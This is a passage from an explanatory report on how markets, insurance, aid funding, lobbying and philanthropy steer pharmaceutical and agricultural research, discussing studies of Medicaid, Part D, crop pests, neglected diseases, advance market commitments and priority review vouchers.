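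The value of the extra drugs is also uncertain. According to Byrski and colleagues, another study found that most of the extra trials after Part D were for less novel drugs. Garthwaite reviewed the whole field in *Economic Markets and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) and concluded that research clearly responds to market opportunities, but that the benefits of the additional research are unclear because it is hard to identify which drugs would not otherwise exist (passage reproduced in Healthcare Economist, *Impact of financial incentives on the value of the marginal drug*, 2025).

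### The Medicaid expansion

The closest test of whether drug research follows money or the number of patients comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Medicaid used to cover mainly families with children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to cover any adult under 65 with an income below 138% of the federal poverty level, and 12.7 million people gained access. In *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (2021, revised 2022), Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern examined whether drug firms then did more research on these people's illnesses.

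Medicaid pays much less for drugs than other American insurers. By law, drug firms must match or beat the lowest price that any private insurer pays. They must pay a further rebate if their list price has risen faster than inflation, and states can negotiate more discounts. The Medicaid expansion therefore differed from Part D mainly in what firms earned from each prescription.

| | Medicare Part D | Medicaid expansion |
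|---|---|---|
| People who gained new coverage | about 5 million | 12.7 million |
| Extra prescriptions | 46 to 158 million | about 60 million by 2015 |
| Who sets prices | Private insurers negotiate | Law requires large rebates |
| Average price of top-selling drugs in 2017 | 100% | 35% of Medicare's price |
| Change in drug development | Large rise | No clear change |

Garthwaite and colleagues used a 2007–2010 household health survey to predict which illnesses would gain paying patients. They focused on the roughly 18 million people who would qualify under the new rules and had lacked insurance for at least part of the year. For each of 98 groups of illnesses, they divided the number of these people who had an illness in the group by the US population. The results ranged from zero to 0.79%, or about 2.4 million people.

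Garthwaite and colleagues then counted almost 58,000 US clinical trials that began between 2004 and 2016. If firms had responded to the Medicaid expansion, trials should have grown faster after 2010 for illnesses with many newly insured patients than for illnesses with few. Trials for both groups of illnesses had followed similar trends before 2010, and the researchers found no evidence that they diverged afterwards. They got much the same result when they ranked illnesses by how much Medicaid drug spending had risen in California, Connecticut and Massachusetts, which expanded their programmes early.

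### What the Medicaid study could have detected

A study can find no effect because there is none or because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. Garthwaite and colleagues did not calculate the smallest effect they could have detected, but their estimates and margins of error allow a rough calculation. The table shows the implied change in trials for the illnesses with the most newly insured patients, compared with illnesses that had none. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for early signs that a drug works, and Phase III trials are the large ones that firms usually need for approval.

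| Type of trial | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 9% more | 9% fewer to 30% more |
| Phase II | 14% more | 1% fewer to 32% more |
| Phase III | 20% fewer | 33% to 4% fewer |

If the newly insured add 10% to the number of paying patients for one of these illnesses, revenue at the usual price would rise by 10%. Firms would then start about 60% more trials with an elasticity of 5, or 2% more with an elasticity of 0.23. The study can rule out only the larger increase. At Medicaid's price, revenue would rise by 3.5%, and trials would increase by about 19% with the higher elasticity or 0.8% with the lower one. The study can't rule out either increase for early trials.

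The result is therefore good evidence that firms don't respond strongly to the number of insured patients alone, regardless of price, but much weaker evidence that they ignored the extra revenue from poor patients. The expansion brought drug firms several billion dollars a year. If the figure was $3 billion, and it takes $2.5 billion in extra revenue to produce one more drug, the expansion would have led to about one more drug a year across all of medicine, which would be very hard to see in these data.

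The drop in Phase III trials is odd, because more paying patients should not make firms run fewer trials. It suggests other trends were changing the number of trials by as much as the effect Garthwaite and colleagues were looking for.

One of Garthwaite and colleagues' alternative measures, the share of an illness's patients who gained coverage (2.9% on average), also gave a different result. Each extra percentage point went with about 4% more Phase I trials and 5% more Phase II trials, both statistically significant. They attributed the pattern to cancer trials. This explanation is reasonable because few of the newly insured had cancer, but the finding of no effect still depends partly on how they measured demand.

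Timing may also have mattered. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could refuse to expand Medicaid, and only 27 states and Washington, D.C. had expanded it as of 2014. The trial data end in 2016, so they may miss trials by firms that waited to see how many states would join. However, firms responded quickly to the changes in vaccine policy.

The newly insured also had different illnesses from Medicare patients, most commonly respiratory, muscle and joint problems. Firms may have had fewer promising drugs ready to develop for these than for diseases of old age. The same law also raised the minimum rebate that firms owed Medicaid, which is another possible explanation, although average rebates hardly changed.

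Low prices are still the most likely reason for the contrast with Part D. Part D was expected to cost the public $800 billion over its first ten years. By one estimate, three-quarters of the new coverage replaced insurance people already had, but even a quarter of that amount would be $20 billion a year, several times what the Medicaid expansion brought in. The two programmes added roughly similar numbers of prescriptions, and firms visibly responded to Part D, which paid more.

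### Lower payments for the same patients

An even cleaner test would change only what firms earn from the same patients. Something close to this happened in 2012, when companies that manage drug benefits for US insurers began refusing to cover many new drugs that had cheaper alternatives. In *Insurance Design and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Agha, Kim and Li (2022) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the risk of exclusion was associated with an 11% fall in later drug development, even though the number of people with each illness had not changed. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Supply is elastic, installment #6437* (2025), Garthwaite cites this study and the Medicaid study as evidence that firms respond to a market's economic size and not just to its number of patients.

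The firms mostly gave up drugs that resembled existing ones, so patients may have lost less than the 11% suggests.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a larger test that is now under way. It lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some of its best-selling drugs. A negotiated price can take effect 9 years after approval for small-molecule drugs, which include most pills, and 13 years after approval for biologics, which are made using living cells. The act also increases demand by capping what Medicare patients pay for drugs at $2,000 a year and extending the most generous subsidy to more people with low incomes.

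Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and Development Intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's Prescription Drug Provisions*, compared large drug firms that earned more of their 2019 revenue from Medicare with those that earned less. Firms that relied more on Medicare raised their research spending more after the act passed, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of two types of measure. This is evidence against a large early cut in research. But the data end in 2024, before any negotiated price took effect, and exclude small companies, which may react differently.

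*Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), from the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group, reported a drop in industry-funded trials of already approved drugs, with no similar drop in government-funded trials. The drop was larger for small molecules, which face negotiation sooner.

Firms often test an approved drug against other illnesses, and an earlier price cut leaves less time to profit from a new use. Both findings can be true, because firms could run fewer of these trials and still spend as much on research overall. Drugs with negotiated prices bring in only about 10% of their makers' revenue, according to a Bentley University study reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Developing a new drug can take 15 years, so it is too early to know whether the act will reduce the number of new drugs.

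### Insurance as a source of demand

In the example of the $2,000 drug and the $4 drug, patients paid for their own treatment, so their incomes determined which drug firms developed. Insurance breaks that link. A retired person with an income of $15,000 can't afford a drug that costs $10,000 a year. But if Medicare Part D covers most of the price, the drug's maker can earn about as much from that person as from a rich patient. The patient then has effective demand, though most of the money comes from taxpayers and other people's premiums.

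For drugs, inequality in personal income matters less than who has insurance and how much the insurer pays. A society with very unequal incomes could still direct research towards the illnesses of its poor if it insured them and paid well for their treatment, but this would be expensive. Medicaid spent about $29 billion on prescription drugs in 2017, after rebates. If the 35% ratio of Medicaid's prices to Medicare's held for every drug, paying Medicare's prices would have cost more than $80 billion.

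Low prices aren't necessarily bad for poor patients, because Medicaid patients can also use drugs that were worth developing because other insurers pay more. Garthwaite and colleagues concluded that Medicaid, and other countries with low drug prices, can probably hold prices down without much effect on research, as long as other American insurers keep paying more. Economists call this free-riding, and *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) includes it among the ways one country's drug policies affect other countries. Free-riding doesn't work for an illness if nearly all its patients have a low-paying insurer or no insurance.

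An insurer can also pay less per patient and still give firms more reason to do research, if it covers enough additional people. If the price falls by half but three times as many patients get the drug, revenue rises by half. China's national health insurance has tried this, demanding large price cuts on new drugs in return for covering them. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) compared trials of these drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect, and estimated that the policy led to 0.56 more trials per disease per year.

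This kind of demand depends on public budgets, which lobbying and changes of government can alter. It also rarely extends to patients in other countries. Medicare, for example, does not pay for patients in Malawi, although governments and charities have sometimes promised in advance to buy a new product for people in poor countries.

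## Research on the diseases and crops of poor countries

Rich and poor countries often lie in different climates, so they have different crop pests and different diseases. A seed or drug designed for a rich country's problems may do little for people elsewhere, even if they can get it cheaply. Economists call this the inappropriate technology hypothesis, and one of the most detailed tests of it comes from farming.

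### Crop pests

The corn rootworm does so much damage in the United States that it is nicknamed the "Billion-Dollar Bug". Seed companies have developed genetically modified corn that is toxic to the rootworm but not to other animals. That corn works less well against the maize stalk borer, a sub-Saharan African insect that destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's corn every year.

Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, examined whether research neglects the pests of poor countries in general. They used a database of all known crop pests and diseases, from insects to viruses, which lists the countries where each one lives and the crops it attacks. They then counted the agricultural patents that mention each pest by name. Moscona (2023) presented these averages from an earlier version of the study:

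| Where the pest lives | Patents worldwide per pest |
|---|---|
| In the United States | 57.2 |
| Not in the United States | 11.1 |
| Only in the United States | 42.1 |
| Only in India | 1.9 |
| Only in Brazil | 1.0 |

India and Brazil are among the world's largest farm producers, so a shortage of crops to protect can't explain the research gap. Farmers' spending power could explain part of it, and so could the location of researchers. On average, a country's inventors filed 1.7 patents for each pest present there and 0.1 for each pest that was not. Local pests are easier to study because inventors already know about them and can test new seeds in nearby fields. Over half of private agricultural research takes place in North America, while most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have none.

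Location seems to matter a good deal. Brazil has many large commercial farms that buy modern seeds and pesticides, yet hardly any patents address the pests found only there.

### How much the mismatch costs farmers

A lack of patents would matter little if seeds bred for American pests worked just as well in Kenya. To test whether they do, Moscona and Sastry measured how much each crop's pests differ between each pair of countries. For example, if corn has ten pests in each of two countries and only four are found in both, the mismatch is 60%. Moscona and Sastry also tracked individual seed varieties from the country where they first appeared to the others they reached.

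In their most cautious estimate, Moscona and Sastry (2022) found that mismatch reduced the transfer of seed varieties by 30% for a typical crop and pair of countries. Almost all of this effect came from mismatch with the three countries that produced the most varieties of a crop. Mismatch with other countries had no measurable effect.

Besides having different pests, Kenya is poorer than the United States and far from it, and its farmers may know less about American seeds. These other differences are the same for corn as for beans, so they can't explain why American varieties of one crop reach Kenya and varieties of another don't. The comparison also accounts for the general quality of a country's seeds for each crop, and for how much another country wants seeds for that crop from any source.

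The same approach works for harvests. If a crop's mismatch with the leading countries was one standard deviation higher, its production was 0.43 standard deviations lower, compared with other crops in the same country. This could still be misleading if mismatched places have worse pests or worse soil for that crop. Moscona and Sastry checked in several ways:

- They adjusted for the yield that soil and climate should allow, and for the direct effect of each pest. The estimate stayed about the same.
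- They replaced the leading countries with every other country in turn. Mismatch with those countries had no effect on average, whereas it should have had one if unusual pests were simply more harmful.
- They compared states within India and within Brazil, and found effects of a similar size.

The best evidence comes from periods when the centres of agricultural research shifted while crop pests stayed where they were. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, governments and foundations paid for crop breeding aimed at certain tropical regions. Production of a crop then grew more in places whose pests resembled those at the new breeding centres. As American biotechnology expanded rapidly after 1990, production grew more in places whose pests resembled those in the United States.

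Moscona and Sastry estimated that unsuitable technology explains 15% to 20% of the differences between countries in farm productivity, leaving the rest to other causes such as machinery, fertiliser and roads. In the 2022 version of their paper, they also estimated that unsuitable technology lowers average productivity worldwide by 58%. Both figures come from comparing the real world with a modelled one where researchers know as much about every pest as they do about those of the leading countries. Moscona and Sastry called this scenario intentionally extreme, so the figures show the size of the problem, not what a realistic research budget could achieve.

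The study is more convincing about the harm to farmers than about the role of their incomes, since it can't fully separate the effect of rich buyers from that of nearby researchers. Its model suggests that poor countries don't have to become rich before research helps them. More research in Brazil, Russia, India and China would on balance help the least productive countries, because the two groups' growing conditions have more in common. For the same reason, a new programme of crop research aimed at India, China and parts of Africa could have large benefits elsewhere.

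### New drugs for tropical diseases

Researchers have studied the same problem in medicine for longer, mostly by counting new drugs. Trouiller and colleagues (2002), in *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases*, found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that firms brought to market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010) repeated the count in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* and found 32, twice as many as the earlier count. That was still little more than 2% of the total, though these diseases caused roughly a tenth of the world's ill health. Pedrique and colleagues (2013) counted approvals from 2000 to 2011 in *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases*. Of 850 new products, 37 were for neglected diseases, but most of these were new versions or new uses of existing drugs. Of the 336 drugs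 with a new active ingredient, only four were for neglected diseases.

More recent counts are higher, but they include vaccines and diagnostic tests as well as drugs, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Regulators or the World Health Organization (WHO) have approved 183 products for neglected diseases since 1999, and 752 more are in development, according to Policy Cures Research figures that Business Quest republished. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) reported that the number in development rose by 55% after 2015.

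Sleeping sickness shows that inventing a drug does not guarantee its supply. Tsetse flies spread the disease, which is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug, eflornithine, existed, but its manufacturer had ended production in 1995 because it was unprofitable (Anderson 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). In 2000 a cream containing eflornithine went on sale in the United States for slowing the growth of women's facial hair. The following year, under public pressure, the manufacturer agreed to supply the drug for sleeping sickness again.

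### Poverty and the other possible causes

Low incomes are the obvious reason for the lack of drugs. Other possible reasons are too few patients, difficult biology, weak patent law, and clinics that are unable to deliver a treatment.

Small patient numbers limit the market for drugs against a few diseases. Doctors now report fewer than 1,000 cases of sleeping sickness a year, which would be a small market even if the patients were rich. But about 250 million people need treatment for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and health programmes still rely on praziquantel, a drug from the 1970s. Cystic fibrosis affects only about 40,000 Americans, yet Vertex, the company that dominates its treatment, earns around $10 billion a year, almost all of it from cystic fibrosis drugs. The comparison is imperfect because praziquantel is cheap and works fairly well, so a replacement is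 less urgent. But it shows that firms will develop drugs for a small number of patients when insurers pay enough for each one.

Scientific difficulty explains missing vaccines better than the small market in poor countries does. Nobody has developed a working HIV vaccine in forty years of trying, although one would sell well in rich countries. The malaria parasite is also a difficult target because it changes form several times inside the body.

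A comparison of HIV and tuberculosis suggests that patients' wealth affects which drugs get developed. Both diseases kill large numbers of people in poor countries, but HIV also infected many people in rich ones, while tuberculosis had far fewer rich patients. Firms developed more than 20 HIV drugs in the 25 years after the first appeared in 1987. Over the same period, regulators approved only one tuberculosis drug that worked in a new way, in 2012. Indian manufacturers made copies of the HIV drugs, and the price of a year's treatment fell from more than $10,000 to about $350 in 2001. African patients therefore benefited from research that rich patients and governments had paid for. Wealth was probably not the only reason HIV received more new drugs, because the two diseases differ biologically and HIV patients campaigned unusually hard for research.

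A 1995 trade agreement, TRIPS, provided a fairly direct test of whether weak patents were holding back research on the diseases of poor countries. It required members of the World Trade Organization, including most poor countries, to introduce drug patents over the following years. In *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, Kyle and McGahan (2012) found that research on those countries' diseases did not increase, although stronger patents were associated with more research on diseases common in rich countries. A patent lets a firm charge more, but this is worth little if its customers cannot afford higher prices.

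The effects of weak health systems are hard to separate from those of poverty, because poor countries can't pay for many clinics, but weak health systems also matter in their own right. A hepatitis B vaccine went on sale in rich countries in the early 1980s, but few infants in the poorest countries received it until after 2000. A firm that expects clinics to reach only a third of patients will expect only a third of the potential sales, however much each patient could pay.

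The evidence suggests that low purchasing power is the main reason there are so few new drugs for diseases found almost entirely among the poor. For vaccines against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, the difficulty of the science may matter as much. More money would still help develop these vaccines, but progress would be slower.

### Who pays for the research

Governments and charities provide most of the money for this research. The main source of data is G-FINDER, an annual survey of funders that began in 2007. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) put total funding at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak after adjusting for inflation. According to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*, funding fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024, the latest year the survey covers. That was the third annual fall in a row.

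Impact Global Health reported that governments provided 63% of the 2023 total, the lowest share on record. Philanthropists gave $929 million, of which 83% came from the Gates Foundation. The foundation's share was about $770 million, or 18% of all funding. Research already depended heavily on a few donors in 2017, when Edwards reported in *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* that two donors were providing two-thirds of the funding.

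Some of these diseases are much more neglected than others. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received more than 70% of the money in Edwards' report. The diseases on the WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases together received $328 million in 2020, after four years of falling funding, according to DNDi's *Research funding shortfalls threaten progress for neglected patients* (2022). In 2023 the survey recorded no research funding for trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. Low funding doesn't always mean neglect, since a common antibiotic already treats trachoma. But tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, against a target of $5 billion a year that governments had agreed at the United Nations, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

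TB Alliance cited an estimate by Impact Global Health that each dollar of neglected-disease research returns more than $400. TB Alliance depends on funding for such research, and the estimate is sensitive to the value analysts put on a year of life. Even if the true return were a tenth as large, the research would be an excellent use of public money. A firm still wouldn't do it, because most of the return is better health for people who can't pay for it.

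Rich countries also give about 90% of their global health research funding to their own institutions, according to Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. That may make the spending easier to defend to voters. But if researchers know most about the problems around them, as the crop patents suggest, it may also make the research less useful to poor countries.

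### Non-profit drug developers

Funders can pay for research in advance, which economists call push funding, or promise to pay for a successful product once it exists, which they call pull funding. Much of the push funding for drugs goes through product development partnerships, non-profit organisations that raise money from donors, get promising compounds and expertise from drug companies, and run the trials. In return, the company usually agrees to sell the finished product cheaply in poor countries.

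Donors set up about a dozen of these partnerships around 2000. One of them, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), worked with the French company Sanofi on acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the drug in June 2026. Patients who would once have received an arsenic injection can now take tablets. The number of patients has fallen so far that no ordinary market would support a new drug.

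A partnership between the WHO and the non-profit PATH set out to develop a meningitis vaccine at a price African governments said they could pay. It found an Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute, that would make one for less than 50 cents a dose. The vaccine protects against the type of meningitis that caused most epidemics in the dry belt south of the Sahara. More than 300 million people have received it since 2010, and that type of meningitis has almost vanished. Vaccines of this kind already existed for other strains, so the scientists needed no major breakthrough, but until then no one had paid for a version that Africans needed.

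With push funding, the donor pays even if the project fails. The donor also has to judge which projects are promising, and a developer that depends on grants has a reason to be optimistic about its own. But a small organisation may have no other way to start, because it has no revenue yet to pay for years of trials.

The partnerships have also lost much of their income. Their funding for neglected diseases fell for five years in a row to a record low in 2023, Anderson reported, and the Gates Foundation cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024. The British government raised its contribution by 55% that year, from $40 million, but it is now cutting foreign aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. At a meeting in Berlin in 2026, Veronika von Messling of Germany's research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal", but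 warned them that good work would no longer guarantee funding.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 donors cut international health funding faster and more deeply than ever before, according to The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026). The United States closed USAID, its aid agency. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reported that Britain made the largest cut in 2026, while Japan gave more.

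Much of the lost money had paid for treatment and prevention, not research. The end of USAID cost the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, half its malaria control funding, and the agency then broke up its division for malaria and parasitic diseases. Christopher Braden, who announced this at a conference of tropical medicine researchers, said that some of the division's work continued elsewhere but that it had lost a lot of expert staff (Davis, 2026, *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities*).

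Cuts to treatment programmes can also reduce research, because those programmes are the main customers for new products. A company developing a malaria drug has less reason to continue if the agencies that would have bought it have closed.

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency and the largest public funder of work on neglected diseases, has fared better. A proposed 40% cut to its budget did not take effect, but it is awarding fewer grants, according to Foster's *The NIH funding crisis that could reshape biotech for years to come*. The total effect on research is still unknown because the G-FINDER figures end in 2024.

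### Promising to buy a vaccine

The $4 drug in the earlier example would bring in $400 million from a hundred million patients and cost $500 million to develop. If a donor promised to add $2 for each patient, revenue would rise to $600 million, and a firm would have reason to develop it. The donor would spend $200 million, and only if the drug worked. The promise would have to be larger if failure were likely. With a 50% chance of success, the firm would need $1 billion in revenue from a successful drug to break even on average, so the donor would have to add $6 for each patient.

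The donor must make this promise before the research begins. After a firm has spent $500 million, it will accept any price above the cost of making each pill, because some revenue is better than none. Buyers will be tempted to offer a price just above that cost, and a firm that expects this won't start the research. The economist Michael Kremer therefore proposed legally binding contracts, now called advance market commitments.

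Donors first tried this for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing several hundred thousand young children a year. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it targeted the strains most common there and missed some important in Africa and Asia. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines that covered those strains too.

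A firm that joined had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it got an extra $3.50 a dose until it had used up its share of the fund. The target was 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised 15% of that, or 30 million doses a year, was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It would earn $7 a dose on about its first 64 million doses and $3.50 on the remaining 236 million. The firm would earn nothing if poor countries didn't want the vaccine, so it had a reason to make one they would use.

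In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) reviewed the results. Three vaccines had qualified, and health workers had vaccinated more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the poorest countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which became available around the same time without such a commitment.

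The main criticism is that the money rewarded firms for vaccines they would have developed anyway. Pfizer and GSK, which received most of the fund, already had suitable vaccines in the last stages of development by 2009 and expected to sell them in rich countries. Pfizer's was soon earning more than $5 billion a year. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières also argued that the price was too high, and campaigned for $5 per child for all three doses, which cost $10.50 at $3.50 each. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute, later offered its vaccine at $2 a dose, which suggests that the price could have been lower, although the institute had also received push funding for development.

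The criticism is largely right about invention. The commitment came too late to cause much of the early research, so its success is weak evidence about whether a similar promise would produce a vaccine that nobody yet knows how to make. It is better evidence about supply, because firms had often waited years before building enough factory capacity to serve poor countries, and here they built it quickly. The comparison with rotavirus supports this, but it involves only two vaccines, and problems particular to the rotavirus vaccine may explain some of the difference.

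A commitment for an early-stage product would have to be much larger, to cover the risk of failure, and would have to define success years in advance. Donors may have to pay for a poor vaccine if the definition is too loose, and a useful one may not qualify if it is too strict.

### Priority review vouchers

The United States has tried a form of pull funding that needs no donor. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease has received a voucher for faster review of another drug. The regulator aims to complete that review in six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it. For a drug that will earn $1 billion a year, four months of sales are worth about $330 million, but the buyer mainly gains earlier revenue, and the regulator may still reject the drug. Vouchers have often sold for around $100 million.

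In effect, the scheme uses rich patients' demand for one drug to pay for research on a disease of poor people. But the reward depends only on US approval, so a company doesn't have to do new research or make the drug affordable. Novartis earned the first voucher in 2009 with a malaria drug it had sold in other countries for years. In 2014 a Canadian firm, Knight, received one for miltefosine, which others had developed with public money more than a decade earlier as a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million.

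Medicines Development for Global Health, a small non-profit developer, used the prospect of a voucher to raise money for trials of moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that a larger company had given up. US regulators approved the drug in 2018. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) reviewed the voucher programmes and found few studies, which reported little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said that vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that profit from vouchers have reason to praise them. A voucher worth about $100 million can rescue a project that is nearly finished, but is probably too small to prompt a company to start one.

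### Paying for better health

The most ambitious proposal would stop a drug's profits from depending on patients' incomes. In *The Health Impact Fund* (2008), the economist Aidan Hollis and the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed that governments put about $6 billion a year into a common fund. A company could register a new drug with the fund and sell it everywhere at roughly the cost of making it. For ten years, the company would receive a share of the money equal to its drug's share of the health gains from all registered drugs.

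If the registered drugs together gave people 20 million extra years of healthy life in one year, the fund would pay $300 for each of those extra years. A malaria drug responsible for a million of them would earn $300 million, whether its patients lived in Malawi or Switzerland. Firms would compete to meet need as measured by healthy years gained. They would also want to help clinics deliver their drugs, because the fund would pay only for drugs that improved patients' health.

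The main difficulty is estimating how much longer or better patients lived than they would have with the next best treatment, often in places with poor medical records. Companies would have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in each estimate. They also couldn't predict their revenue, because the payment per year of health would fall if many successful drugs were registered. And because registration is voluntary, companies would still sell drugs for rich patients at high prices wherever that was more profitable.

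Governments have not created the fund. A firm that relied on it would have to begin research perhaps ten years before receiving its first payment and trust that governments would still be contributing by then. For the pneumococcal vaccine, donors signed binding agreements and the World Bank committed to pay even if a donor defaulted. After the aid cuts of 2025, companies would have good reason to ask for a similar guarantee.

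## Lobbying, political spending and private funders of research

Firms, patients and donors can use money to influence which technologies get built without buying any products. They can press a government to change its research budget, subsidies, patent lengths, product liability rules or required safety tests. They can also pay scientists directly.

The trials that followed Medicare Part D and the changes in vaccine policy are good evidence that rules affect research. It is much harder to show that money affects the rules, because spending records don't show what the government would have done without the money.

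Campaigners sometimes succeed with little money. In the early 1980s, families of Americans with rare diseases pressed Congress to help pay for treatments, and the television drama *Quincy, M.E.* took up their cause. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave firms tax credits for trials and seven years of exclusive sales. Wesley Yin (2008) found that the act led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but much less for the rarest.

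### Patient groups and public research money

According to *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allocates around $50 billion a year to medical research, about half of what US drug companies spend. Patient groups lobby for a share of the NIH money.

To test whether this lobbying works, Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, tracked lobbying and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases, including cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease, between 1998 and 2008. Congress rarely orders the NIH to study a particular disease, but its committees often write reports urging the agency to study one more. Hegde and Sampat called these passages "soft earmarks" and used them to trace how lobbying might influence the NIH.

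Diseases whose advocates lobbied more received more soft earmarks. These earmarks were associated with more funding from special grant programmes, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has some discretion over the topic. They had no clear link to the ordinary grants that outside scientists review, which make up most of the NIH's awards. Any influence therefore seems limited to a minority of the budget.

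Lobbying may also have helped the NIH make better funding decisions. Groups lobbied more for diseases that did more harm, and the link between lobbying and funding was stronger where the science was promising. One would expect this pattern if advocates were giving officials useful information, such as that a new treatment was ready for testing.

The evidence that lobbying affects grants is weaker than NYU Stern, where Hegde works, suggested when it announced that lobbying "does have an effect." A scientific discovery can prompt both patients to lobby and the NIH to spend more, so lobbying and spending could rise together even if the lobbying had no effect. Rachel Kahn Best (2012) found a similar pattern among 53 mostly more common diseases over 19 years. Those with strong advocacy groups received millions of dollars more, but the same objection applies.

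Neither result shows that richer patients get more research. A comparison by Farooq and colleagues (2020) comes closer. Sickle cell disease affects about 100,000 Americans, most of them Black, while cystic fibrosis affects about 40,000, most of them white. Both are inherited and shorten lives. Average yearly research funding per patient between 2008 and 2018 was:

| Source of money | Cystic fibrosis | Sickle cell disease |
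|---|---|---|
| US government | $2,807 | $812 |
| Charitable foundations | $7,690 | $102 |

Public funding per patient was about 3.5 times higher for cystic fibrosis than for sickle cell disease, and charitable funding was about 75 times higher. The charitable money also influenced what a company developed. From 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid about $150 million towards a drug programme that Vertex later took over, and in 2014 the foundation sold its rights to royalties for $3.3 billion. This is a clear case of private funding that didn't follow the number of patients, but two diseases can't establish a general rule, and people choose this pair because the contrast is so large.

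Drug companies also pay for much of the advocacy. Patients For Affordable Drugs (2023), a group that campaigns for lower prices, cited a study in which more than 80% of the 104 largest US patient groups took money from drug or device makers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that such funding makes patient groups more sympathetic to the industry's positions. Companies may also choose to fund groups that already agree with them.

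Even very heavy spending can fail to stop a law. In 2022 drug and health companies spent $373.7 million on lobbying and campaign donations, an annual record, according to Patients For Affordable Drugs. Much of it went towards stopping laws that would lower prices, but Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act that August. The industry may still have won concessions, such as the years that must pass before Medicare can negotiate a new drug's price.

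### Donors and university science

Foundations and private institutes paid for most US research in the early twentieth century, and the government took over that role only after the Second World War (Disinformation Chronicle, *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*). In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation decided to support biologists who used the methods of physics and chemistry. Its director of natural sciences, Warren Weaver, named the field "molecular biology". Historians disagree about how far the foundation created the field and how far it backed work that was already under way.

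Private donors are once again rich enough to be a significant source of research funding. In 2014 the New York Times article *Billionaires with big ideas are privatizing American science* estimated that about 40 of the richest science donors had combined assets of more than $250 billion. Fiona Murray (2013) found that philanthropy provides almost 30% of the research funds of leading American universities, counting income from past gifts.

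Even when donors supply a large share of the money, they increase research without redirecting it if they choose the same projects as public agencies. Murray found that this is roughly what happens in the United States. Donors concentrate on medical research that is close to producing treatments, which already gets a great deal of federal money, and do little to fill the gaps that the government leaves. Some foundations have tried to do the opposite. One coalition started a campaign to double private spending on basic research, to $5 billion a year, to offset the money going into health and other popular fields.

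Scientists are also hard to redirect. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH competitions for research on specified topics and found that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to move even slightly away from their existing work. A donor who wants to build a new field will often do better by training new people, which takes many years.

Donors have the most control over research that few others fund. The Gates Foundation provides 18% of neglected-disease funding, and this money gives it far more influence over malaria research than the same amount would over cancer research. There is good evidence that donors can build up a small field or rescue research on a single disease, but little evidence that they have changed the overall direction of university science.

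### Old industries against new products

Lobbies can also slow a technology after someone has invented it. A French chemist invented margarine in 1869, after Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap butter substitute. American dairy farmers campaigned against it, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound. In 1902 Congress raised the tax to ten cents for margarine dyed yellow to look like butter. The federal tax lasted until 1950 and fell mainly on people who couldn't afford butter. The farmers were numerous and well organised, though not especially rich.

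Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested whether this happens often by following the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. Lobbying records don't exist for most of that period, so they detected lobbying indirectly.

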